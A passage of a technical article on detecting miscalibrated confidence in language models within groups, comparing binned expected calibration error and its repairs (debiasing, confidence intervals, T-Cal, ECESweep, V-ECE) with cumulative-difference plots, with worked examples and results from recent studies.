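# Detecting miscalibrated confidence within groups: binned error, cumulative differences and multicalibration for language models

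## Stated confidence, correctness and calibration within groups

A large language model is a program that answers questions by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. A confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1 attached to an answer, can help a reader tell them apart if it is calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Statisticians applied this idea to weather forecasts long before anyone applied it to language models.

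A model can be calibrated over all its answers together and still be miscalibrated on medical questions or on questions in Swahili. Calibration within groups is the stricter requirement that the model also be calibrated on each group. A group is any set of answers that share a feature of the question, the user or the response. Groups can overlap, so an answer to a medical question in Swahili belongs to both the medical group and the Swahili group.

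### Where a confidence comes from

Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For an answer of T tokens, researchers often take the T-th root of this product so that longer answers don't get lower values just because of their length. For multiple-choice questions, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) rescales the probabilities of the option letters to add up to 1 and uses the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. The method needs access to token probabilities, which companies often withhold for their leading models. It is also less informative when the model reasons in writing first, because once the reasoning has named option C, the letter C is a very likely next token whether or not it is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues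 (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared token probabilities with stated ones.

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model gives in its own text, such as "80% sure". Anyone can get it by asking the model. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) told models to answer and then give an integer from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models for an option letter and a number on a scale where 25 means a blind guess among four options.

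*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence stated before a model reasons, which estimates its chance of solving the problem at all, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. A model that solves a hard sum in half of its attempts may reasonably state 0.5 before working and 0.95 after a calculation that checks out.

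A separate program can also supply the confidence number. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes an outside predictor that estimates how likely a response is to be correct from the question, the model's written reasoning and the response itself. The starting estimate can come from another language model that checks the answer. The procedure then adjusts this estimate without changing the model that wrote the answer. "Score" means any number between 0 and 1 used as a confidence, whether stated by the model, read from token probabilities or produced by such a predictor.

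A user ordinarily sees only the model's text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) concludes that stated confidence deserves evaluation in its own right, since token probabilities stay inside the system. An outside predictor's score may still reach the user indirectly, as a warning beside a doubtful answer.

Whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated evidently depends on the model, the task and the language, so a result about token probabilities is weak evidence about the confidence a model states to users. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, recorded both on the same questions for five small open models. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy.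 On easier tests, neither was consistently better calibrated. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that token probabilities were the best calibrated signal on multiple-choice questions in seven languages and stated numbers the worst. On one set of translated exam questions, Grimbly found stated confidence worse than token probability in 16 African languages but not in English. But Michael and colleagues often found stated confidence slightly better for GPT-4o and two Llama models.

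### How an answer counts as correct

Measuring calibration also requires marking each answer 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong). The evaluator can mark multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, and a program can check the final result of a mathematics problem or run tests on computer code. Free-form answers are harder to mark. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) sorts the usual methods into three families: word overlap with a reference answer, similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, and judgment by a second language model. If a method gives a graded score, someone has to choose the cut-off that turns it into a 1 or a 0. The choice of method matters because word-overlap measures and model judges disagree substantially, according to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025).

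Marking can go wrong even when the answers are single letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee used a marking rule that accepted the correct letter only at the start of the output or of its last line. When a prompt asked the models to reason first, measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 0.705–0.897 to 0.098–0.198. Changing only the marking rule reversed most of the drop. An analyst who trusted the first marks would have wrongly concluded that the models were severely overconfident. The same error can affect a single group, for instance if a model judge misreads answers in one language.

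Studies also need a rule for handling refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random answer with confidence 0.25, because dropping refusals would favor models that refuse the hard questions. Michael and colleagues drop responses they cannot parse and keep only the questions that every model answered. In *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals fell on one question type, recalling a specific word from a well-known text, often because the model declined for copyright reasons. In a group like that, how refusals are handled can affect the result as much as the model's confidence does.

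### Calibration overall and calibration in a group

For each answer i from 1 to n, pᵢ is its confidence, yᵢ is its mark, and yᵢ − pᵢ is its residual. At confidence 0.8, a correct answer has a residual of +0.2 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.8. The average residual over a set of answers equals accuracy minus mean confidence, so a negative average means overconfidence and a positive one means underconfidence. Michael and colleagues, like ffrench-Constant and colleagues, subtract in the opposite order, so overconfidence is positive in their results.

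Confidences are calibrated if, for every value p that occurs,

Pr(y = 1 | confidence = p) = p.

They are calibrated within a group G if the same equation holds among the answers in G:

Pr(y = 1 | confidence = p, answer in G) = p.

An average residual of zero is a weaker condition than either equation, because overconfidence at 0.9 can offset underconfidence at 0.6. Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model is perfectly calibrated if it states 0.7 every time and is right 70% of the time.

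Suppose now that the groups do not overlap and together contain every answer. Let d(p) be the pooled gap at confidence p, that is, the accuracy of all answers at p minus p. Let d_G(p) be the same gap within group G, and w_G(p) the share of the answers at p that come from G. Then

d(p) = Σ w_G(p) · d_G(p), summed over the groups.

If every group is calibrated, all the terms are zero and the pooled answers are calibrated too. But the pooled answers can also be calibrated when the groups are not, because gaps of opposite sign cancel.

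### Errors that cancel between groups

Take a model that answers 500 history questions and 500 medical questions and states 0.8 each time.

| Group | Answers | Stated confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 500 | 0.8 | 450 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Medicine | 500 | 0.8 | 350 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 | 0.8 | 0 |

The model is underconfident in history and overconfident in medicine. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because a calibrated model answering 500 questions at 0.8 confidence would score within about two points of 80% roughly two times in three, and both groups are ten points away. Yet any pooled measure that compares accuracy with confidence is zero. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual one, sorts answers into bins by confidence. All 1,000 answers have the same confidence, so history and medicine fall into the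 same bin however the bins are chosen.

Bins can also hide miscalibration within a single group. Suppose a model gives 200 medical answers at 0.81 confidence and gets 182 of them right (91%), then gives 200 more at 0.89 and gets 158 right (79%). A bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.85, because the two errors cancel. Narrower bins would reveal these errors, but they would not help in the history and medicine example, where the analyst needs to know the topic of each question.

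Fedorova and colleagues report a real case of cancellation, in an outside predictor's scores rather than in stated confidence. They had already adjusted the predictor to be calibrated on each topic. Among computer-security responses that it scored between 70% and 80%, the mean score was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. They then separated the responses whose written reasoning had considered several plausible answers. Those were right 50.0% of the time at a mean score of 75.6%, and the rest were right 90.6% of the time at a mean score of 76.4%. A predictor calibrated on a topic can therefore still be miscalibrated on narrower groups within it, including groups that nobody named in advance.

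There is good evidence that the error in stated confidence varies in size, and even in sign, with the type of question. Michael and colleagues gave 11 models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the age at which the person would die and state the probability that the guess would fall within a set number of years of the truth. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. These opposite errors occur mostly at different confidence levels, so comparing stated and true probabilities at each level, with all questions pooled, could reveal some of the error that would cancel out in a single overall average.

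The calibration of newer models also varies by question type. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about land change, using four decades of satellite records. Models can compute the answers to some questions from recorded variables, while other questions need a map. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 0.94 on the computed questions and got 91.8% right. On the mapping questions, it stated 0.91 and got 66.1% right. Claude Opus 5.5 was underconfident on both types. It stated 0.71 on the computed questions and got 94.2% right, and stated 0.63 on the mapping questions and got 78.8% right.

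A model's underconfidence about history does not help a person with a medical question. In the example, answers stated at 0.8 are wrong one time in ten in the history half and three times in ten in the medical half, but nothing in their text shows this difference. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely heavily on confident wording in every language it covers. Speakers of different languages can also interpret expressions of confidence differently, a problem that numbers partly avoid. When Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages what probability a phrase conveyed, Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-certainty phrases, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to low-certainty phrases. A phrase that is well calibrated for one group of readers may therefore mislead another.

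### Stated confidences fall on a few round values

The example gives every answer the same confidence, which is more realistic than it may seem. Dai and Wang report the distribution of confidence for six models, on a scale from 0 to 100, across three question sets covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

| Model | Commonest value (share of answers) | Share of top three values | Distinct values used | Multiples of five |
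|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 96.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 88.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 95.3% |

The most common values are 90, 95 and 100, so a typical stated confidence is higher than the 0.8 in the example, and it is also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those it rated 95. The preference for round numbers persisted on a different scale. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 0 and 73, between 71% and 83% of the replies were still multiples of five.

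Xiong and colleagues had already found in 2024 that stated confidences mostly fell between 80% and 100% and on multiples of five, according to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 5% of stated confidences in three open models were below 0.5, and that confidences for wrong answers also clustered at high values. Training one of the models with a reward for calibration reduced its calibration error, but its confidences stayed concentrated on a few values. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), stated confidences after such training still offered only 10 to 22 usable thresholds, compared with 372 for a separate readout on mathematics problems.

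Stated confidence is coarse partly because the model writes down a single number. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) compares the number that Qwen3-32B writes with an average that users don't see, taken over all the digits it might have written and weighted by their token probabilities. On each of four datasets, the written numbers took at most 12 distinct values, while the weighted averages took at least 630.

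Stated confidence varies by model and task. On the age-at-death questions of Michael and colleagues, multiples of five made up 91.4% of the confidences from ordinary chat models and 61.1% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 18.0%. Models may give more precise numbers on these questions because they can calculate the probability. Models also differ in how high their confidences are. In *EarthRecord*, the share of answers at 0.9 or above ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 89.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 45.4%.

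When a model uses only 20 or so confidence values, an analyst can examine each one separately instead of averaging over a range. This reveals much of what bins can hide, at least for values with enough answers, but it still mixes groups. For example, GPT-5.2's 85% accuracy at a stated confidence of 95 is an average over questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and popular misconceptions.

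## Binned calibration error: what it hides, what it invents and how it is repaired

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), an analyst sorts n answers into K bins by confidence, compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) · |accₖ − confₖ|, summed over the bins k = 1, …, K.

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, accₖ is the share that are correct, and confₖ is their mean confidence. The gap accₖ − confₖ is the average residual in the bin. An ECE of 0.06 means that confidence and accuracy differ by six percentage points on average across bins. A common variant squares the gaps before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight. Several of the repairs below apply only to this squared ECE.

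The two common types of bin are equal-width bins, which divide the confidence scale into equal intervals such as 0–0.1 and 0.1–0.2, and equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs et al., 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice in machine learning. Equal-width bins suit confident models badly, because most answers land in the top bin and only a handful land in each lower one. In the paper's simulations, which were fitted to the scores of image classifiers, equal-mass bins consistently gave the less biased estimate.

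### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.82 confidence and gets 88 right, then gives 100 at 0.88 and gets 82 right. If one bin covers 0.8 to 0.9, the two errors cancel and the ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 0.85 separates the two sets, each with a six-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE becomes 0.06.

With unlimited data, binning can only lower the error in this way. Let w(p) be the share of all answers that have confidence p, and d(p) the accuracy at p minus p. The true calibration error is Σ w(p)·|d(p)| over all values of p. A bin B contributes the absolute value of the sum of its gaps, and by the triangle inequality

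|Σ w(p)·d(p)| ≤ Σ w(p)·|d(p)|, summed over the values p in B.

The total binned error is never larger than the true calibration error, and the two are equal only if the gaps between confidence and accuracy within each bin all have the same sign. Binning therefore doesn't change the measured error of a model that is overconfident at every level. If a model is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at neighboring ones, the gaps can cancel within bins and reduce the binned error to zero.

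Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove the same inequality for squared gaps. For any fixed set of bins and any model with continuous scores, they also construct data on which the binned error is 0 but the true error (the root of the average squared gap) is at least 0.49. This could happen if the confidences were close to 0.5 and the model were always right at half of the values in a bin and always wrong at the other half. Nobody expects a real model to behave like that, but no finite sample can rule it out unless the analyst assumes something about how quickly accuracy changes with confidence.

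The loss also appears in practice. Kumar and colleagues adjusted an image classifier's scores with a standard recalibration method and measured the remaining error on 25,000 images. It was about 0.02 with 15 bins but higher with finer bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin value. However, finer bins can raise the measured error for another reason, which also follows from the triangle inequality.

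### Noise that looks like miscalibration

In a finite sample, splitting a bin cannot lower the measured ECE, by the same argument as above with residuals of single answers in place of true gaps. With one bin, ECE is the distance between overall accuracy and mean confidence. With one bin per answer, it is the average of |y − p|, which is large even for a perfectly calibrated model. At a confidence of 0.8, for example, |y − p| is 0.2 four times in five and 0.8 one time in five, which averages 0.32. Every choice of bins between these extremes includes some of this noise.

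The amount is easy to calculate. Take a perfectly calibrated group of 100 answers with confidences near 0.8, and sort them into ten equal-mass bins. Each bin holds ten answers, of which eight should be right on average. By chance the number right is usually seven, eight or nine, sometimes six or ten, and its average distance from eight is 0.97. The average gap in a bin is therefore 0.097. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, a bin that is lucky does not offset a bin that is unlucky, and the expected ECE of the whole group is also 0.097. With 10,000 answers each bin holds 1,000, and the expected ECE falls to 0.010. A good approximation for K equal-mass bins and confidences near p is

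expected ECE of a calibrated group ≈ √( 2·p(1 − p)·K / (π·n) ).

A calibrated group with a hundredth as many answers therefore has ten times the binned calibration error. The last column below repeats the calculation for a truly overconfident group, with confidences near 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.6.

| Answers in group | Answers per bin | Expected ECE, calibrated | Expected ECE, overconfident by 0.2 |
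|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.097 | 0.210 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.200 |

The bias is largest for perfectly calibrated groups. It nearly vanishes when the true error is large, because noise then seldom changes the sign of a gap. Roelofs and colleagues found that, for every estimator they compared, the bias grew as the simulated model came closer to perfect calibration. Ranking groups by ECE therefore tends to put small, well-calibrated groups too high on the list of problems.

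The expected ECE of a calibrated group depends on its confidences as well as its size, so equal sample sizes alone do not make two groups comparable. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so a calibrated group of 100 hard questions answered with confidences near 0.5 has an expected ECE of 0.123 in ten bins, while a calibrated group of 100 easy questions with confidences near 0.95 has 0.060.

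Binning can err in both directions, so the best number of bins depends on the sample. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. It also depended on the distribution of confidences and on the true gaps, which the analyst is trying to estimate.

### Round confidences and bin edges

Confidences that models state in words mostly fall on multiples of 0.05, so they can land exactly on a bin edge, as 0.9 does with ten equal-width bins. Some definitions, including the one in Kumar and colleagues, put an edge value in the lower bin, and others put it in the upper bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of three confidences and gets 80 right at 0.85, 95 right at 0.90 and 95 right at 0.95. If 0.90 joins the lower bin, its underconfidence cancels the overconfidence at 0.85 and the ECE is 0. If it joins the upper bin, the ECE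 is 0.033. Rounding can also change the bin, because seven times 0.1 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic is slightly more than 0.7, and a confidence of 0.7 can then fall on the wrong side of an edge meant to be at 0.7.

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists such jumps among the general disadvantages of bins, since a tiny change in one confidence can move an answer into the next bin. The jump involves one answer at a time with continuous scores, but it can involve a third of the dataset with stated confidences.

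Equal-mass bins have this problem too. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42% of its answers in Dai and Wang's tests, so ten bins of equal size would have to divide those identical answers among at least five bins. The confidences don't determine which answer goes where, so the division adds noise but no resolution. It can also inflate the ECE if a program sorts pairs of confidence and correctness, because wrong answers then come before right ones wherever confidences tie. A calibrated set of 100 answers at 0.8 would fill two bins with wrong answers and eight with right ones, giving an ECE of 0.32 instead of something near 0.

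The natural alternative is to give each distinct value its own bin. Gaps at different values then cannot cancel, and with enough data the result is the true calibration error. Rare values remain a problem. GPT-5.2 used 21 values, and 18 of them shared about 15% of the answers. In a group of 100 answers, about 15 would be spread over those 18 values, many of them alone. In a calibrated group, a lone answer at 0.8 has an expected gap of 0.32, so 15 of them would add about 0.05 to the ECE. An analyst can merge the rare values, but that again means choosing bins. The method fails for token probabilities or the scores of an outside predictor, which seldom repeat, because nearly every answer gets its own bin.

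Distinct confidence values do permit a simple test. If m answers have confidence p and c of them are correct, c should be close to mp under calibration, and (c − mp)² / (mp(1 − p)) is the squared discrepancy divided by its expected value. If the confidences are calibrated, the sum of these ratios over all values approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per value, as long as each value has enough answers. A stated confidence of 100% doesn't need this test, because a single wrong answer shows that it is not calibrated.

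### The case for keeping bins

People who use binned error know most of this, and their first reason for continuing to use it is that it is easy to read. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence bin by bin, so a reader can see, for example, that answers stated at 80–90% confidence were right 71% of the time. The diagram also shows where on the confidence scale the problem lies, which a single number cannot show. Lane recommends placing each marker at the mean confidence of its bin rather than at the center, and adding error bars. The error number is also easy to interpret. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) propose a method without bins in *V-ECE*, but they grant that the absolute calibration error is directly interpretable as the average amount of probability by which a model is wrong.

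Comparability is a weaker argument for binned ECE. Most published work reports it, and a shared convention such as 15 bins lets readers compare new results with old ones. But even with the same bins, the noise depends on the sample size. The convention therefore supports a comparison of two models on the same 10,000 questions much better than a comparison of 10,000 English answers with 100 Swahili ones, and the purpose of measuring calibration within groups is to make comparisons like the second.

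Defenders of binned error can also say that its bias is well understood and that repairs exist. Good evidence suggests that bins, used with care, lose little accuracy. Berta and colleagues built a benchmark from 176 classifiers of tabular data. They fitted a separate model to the real outcomes, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new outcomes from them, so they knew each classifier's true calibration error. On the absolute error, plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with their own default method. But the test sets had between 915 and 10,177 samples, so each bin held at least 60, and the result does not justify using 15 bins for a group of 100 samples.

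### Subtracting the noise

The bias of squared ECE has a simple source. If a bin holds m answers with residuals r₁, …, rₘ, its squared gap is

(1/m²) · ( Σ rᵢ² + Σ rᵢrⱼ ), where the second sum runs over pairs of different answers.

In a calibrated group, the residuals of two different answers are unrelated, so the products rᵢrⱼ average zero. The squares rᵢ² are never negative and average p(1 − p). The whole bias thus comes from multiplying each residual by itself. A debiased estimate leaves those terms out and averages only the products of different answers:

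(1/(m(m − 1))) · Σ rᵢrⱼ, over i ≠ j.

If a bin holds ten answers at confidence 0.8 and seven are right, the gap is −0.1 and its square is 0.01. The debiased estimate of the squared gap is −0.013. It is negative because the squared gap is below 0.016, the average for a calibrated bin of this size. Averaging over bins lets negative values like this one offset positive ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that, because of this cancellation, the number of samples the debiased estimate needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to the number of bins as it does for the plain estimate.

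Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, show that the correction can change which of two models looks worse. They constructed a calibrated model and a miscalibrated one for which the uncorrected squared ECE is, on average, higher for the calibrated model once the sample is large. The debiased estimate ranks them correctly. The example is extreme, as they say, and a different number of bins would avoid the misranking.

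Debiasing does not solve the problem of choosing bins. It removes error created by noise, but cannot recover error that cancels out within a wide bin. In the example with 0.82 and 0.88, the debiased estimate for a single bin is still close to zero. Debiasing also applies only to squared gaps. Lee and colleagues state that nobody knew how to debias the absolute version, which most papers report. Taking the square root of a debiased estimate returns it to the familiar units, but the root is undefined when the estimate is negative and reintroduces some bias otherwise.

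### Putting an interval around the estimate

Even an unbiased estimate can be far off in a small group, so an evaluator needs to know how uncertain it is. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, derive an interval for squared ECE from the debiased estimate. The estimate's random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the model is miscalibrated, but shrinks faster and follows a different formula if the model is calibrated. The method therefore computes an interval for the miscalibrated case, keeps it from going below zero, and includes zero in the interval if the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration. The usual shortcut, the bootstrap, recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the data. In their simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should, especially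 when the calibration error was small.

Sun and colleagues also tried their method on confidence that language models state in words. Four open models answered 100 multiple-choice questions on business ethics. The ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 37.3% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.0% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.2% for Qwen-3-14B. Only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated according to the interval, though many readers would take all four figures as signs of miscalibration. This fits the calculation above, in which a calibrated group of 100 had an expected ECE of 9.7% with only ten bins.

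The other three models may still be miscalibrated, because a hundred questions are too few to detect much besides severe miscalibration. In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, tests based on binned error needed at least 500 samples to reliably detect a miscalibration below 10%, and more than 10,000 to detect one of 2%.

The interval still requires choosing a number of bins, and the theory gives only loose guidance. To minimize the average squared error of the estimate, Sun and colleagues suggest a number that grows as n raised to the power 2/(4s + 1), where s describes how smoothly the gap d(p) varies with confidence. For 10,000 answers this is about 40 if s = 1 and about 460 if s = 0.5, before any constant factor, and s is unknown for any given model. The theory also assumes that confidences spread over the whole range and that the number of answers in each bin grows with the data. Stated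 confidences that take only 20 round values do not meet that assumption, so the result for the four models is better read as a useful approximation than as a guarantee.

### Testing at several bin widths at once

An analyst who doesn't know the right number of bins can try many. Doing so informally is dangerous, because one of the attempts will eventually look significant by luck. Lee and colleagues turn it into a proper test, which they call T-Cal. The steps are as follows:

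1. Compute the debiased squared ECE with 2 bins, then 4, 8, 16 and so on.
2. For each number of bins, find how large the estimate would have to be to count as surprising if the model were calibrated.
3. Divide the permitted rate of false alarms equally among the tests.
4. Report miscalibration if any of the estimates exceeds its threshold.

With 10,000 answers there are about two dozen tests, so keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5% means allowing each test a rate of about 0.2%. Lee and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds by consistency resampling. The analyst repeatedly draws confidences from the data, randomly marks each answer correct with a probability equal to its confidence, and recomputes the estimate. The simulated model is calibrated by construction, so the results show what noise alone produces.

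Wide bins detect faults that extend over a broad range of confidence, while narrow bins detect faults that change sign quickly. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can detect every fault. If the gap changes sign over intervals shorter than the spacing between answers, the data look the same as data from a calibrated model. Detection is possible only if the gap varies smoothly enough. The test's limit on false alarms holds without this assumption.

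The size of an ECE is poor evidence of miscalibration by itself, as Lee and colleagues' results on image classifiers illustrate. They recalibrated several networks and tested each with T-Cal or, in a supplementary role, binomial tests. A ResNet-50 with an ECE of 0.62% failed the test, while a VGG-19 recalibrated the same way passed with an ECE of 1.13%.

T-Cal requires a choice of significance level instead of a choice of bins, and it reports whether miscalibration was detected, not how large it is. A pass means that the data contain no significant evidence of miscalibration, which is easy to achieve in a small group. In a large group, a failure can reflect trivial miscalibration. As Lane notes, with enough data a test will reject any real model, since none is perfectly calibrated. T-Cal is also meant for scores that vary continuously. For scores with few distinct values, Lee and colleagues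 advise classical tests, such as the chi-squared test above, and these are better suited to most stated confidences.

### Letting the data or the target set the number of bins

ECESweep, which Roelofs and colleagues introduced, uses the data to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and increases the number by one until accuracy falls from any bin to the next more confident one. It then computes the ECE with the last number of bins that produced no fall. The reasoning is that a model should be right at least as often when it is more confident, so a fall in accuracy is probably noise from bins that have become too small.

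In simulations fitted to ten image classifiers, ECESweep had on average about 30% less bias than the debiased estimate with 15 equal-mass bins, but the debiased estimate was better for perfectly calibrated models. As Roelofs and colleagues note, the choice therefore depends on how miscalibrated the analyst expects the model to be. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, used ECESweep for all their calibration measurements on 30 open language models, with confidences derived from token probabilities.

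Users of ECESweep must still decide whether to accept its assumption that accuracy rises with confidence. In the example with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88, the two bins have accuracies of 0.88 and 0.82. Because accuracy falls, the procedure stops immediately, goes back to a single bin and returns an error of 0. It therefore treats the miscalibration that a single bin hides as noise. Roelofs and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that classifiers trained to maximize likelihood should be more accurate at higher scores, but this argument does not obviously extend to numbers that a language model writes in its text. Noise also makes accuracy fall at a smaller number of bins in small groups, so ECESweep will tend to use fewer bins for small groups than for large ones. Differences in measured error between groups may then come from the different numbers of bins.

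A different approach is to decide beforehand how large an error matters and to use the finest bins that can still detect it. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives a formula for the largest useful number of equal-width bins:

N = n²ε⁴ / (8z²), rounded down.

Here ε is the smallest error worth detecting, and z is the value from the normal distribution that matches the analyst's target for total risk (1.645 for a target of 0.1). Total risk is the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss.

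The rule concerns predictions of continuous quantities, not right-or-wrong answers. For example, a forecaster might predict a distribution for tomorrow's temperature. Once the temperature is known, we can compute the fraction of the distribution that lay below it. If the forecasts are calibrated, these fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test checks whether equal-width bins hold equal numbers of them. In Kipnis's example there are 5,000 fractions, and their density swings 20% above and below the even level in 50 cycles. The error is 0.127, and the formula gives 303 bins. With 50 bins, each bin would cover exactly one cycle, so the swings would cancel out and the test would miss the miscalibration completely. With 303 bins, about 96% of it remains visible. With thousands of bins, it would be visible in principle but lost in noise.

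An evaluator can't apply the formula directly to a language model's confidences, because there is no reason to expect them to be evenly spread and because the relevant quantity in each bin is the share of correct answers, not the number of answers. The same trade-off exists, though, and the formula gives a rough idea of how severe it is. The number of bins grows with the square of the sample size, so cutting the sample from 5,000 to 500 would reduce the bins from 303 to three, and with 100 samples the formula gives none. Halving the error to be detected divides the number of bins by 16. Even where the formula applies, the analyst has to choose both ε and the acceptable risk.

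### Measuring on held-out answers

Binned ECE uses the same answers both to compute a bin's accuracy and to measure miscalibration against it. V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, separates the two steps. It fits a recalibration function, which predicts accuracy from confidence, to part of the answers. On the remaining answers, it uses only whether the function predicts underconfidence or overconfidence. Each held-out answer contributes its residual y − p if the function predicts underconfidence, and p − y if it predicts overconfidence. The estimate is the average contribution, and the procedure rotates through five parts of the data so that every answer is held out once.

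If the predicted direction is right at every confidence, the contributions average to the true absolute error. Wrong directions lower the average, so V-ECE is on average no higher than the true error. In a calibrated group no direction is right, and the contributions average to zero. In the benchmark of 176 classifiers, most methods that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the absolute error in 69–98% of trials, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13–34%. In the median case, the default version recovered 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the squared error, whose estimate also depends on the size of the predicted gap.

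This estimate doesn't require choosing bins, but it can depend heavily on the choice of recalibration function, as the example with 0.82 and 0.88 shows. Temperature scaling, a popular method with one adjustable number, moves all confidences above 0.5 in the same direction. It would move one of the two values in the right direction and the other in the wrong one, so the estimate would be about 0. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never falls, which here is a flat line at 0.85. That curve is wrong about the accuracy at both values, but it lies above 0.82 and below 0.88, so both directions are right and the estimate is the full 0.06. Berta and colleagues recommend a more flexible function, which adds decision trees to temperature scaling. They chose it for its performance on tabular data, and it may not be the best option for a language model with 20 distinct confidences.

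V-ECE can report a group's overconfidence and underconfidence as separate amounts, which ordinary ECE cannot. But a recalibration function fitted to only 100 answers will often adjust confidence in the wrong direction, so V-ECE tends to be too low for small groups. It is therefore likely to make a badly miscalibrated small group look better than it is, whereas binned ECE makes small groups look worse. An evaluator who fits one function to all groups together would have more data, but would miss any group whose error runs opposite to that of the rest.

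## Cumulative differences: testing calibration without bins

To compute binned error, an analyst must choose which answers to average together before knowing where the errors are. Mark Tygert, a researcher at Meta, and colleagues avoid this choice by keeping a running sum of the residuals. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) proposed the plot described below, and *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) compared the resulting statistics with ECE.

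### From residuals to a plot

For one group of n answers, the steps are as follows:

1. Sort the answers from the lowest confidence to the highest.
2. Compute the residual y − p of each answer.
3. Add up the residuals in that order, and divide every running sum by n.
4. Plot the result against the share of answers added so far.

After k answers the height of the curve, called the cumulative difference, is

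Cₖ = (1/n) · Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, k, with C₀ = 0.

Each answer moves the curve 1/n to the right and (y − p)/n up or down, so the slope at that answer is its residual. A single residual is mostly noise, but the slope of a straight line between two distant points on the curve is the average residual of the answers between them, which is their accuracy minus their mean confidence. The curve falls where the model is overconfident, rises where it is underconfident and stays roughly level where it is calibrated. Calibration at a given confidence shows in the curve's slope there, not its height, so if the curve is far below zero but level at high confidence, the overconfidence came from less confident answers.

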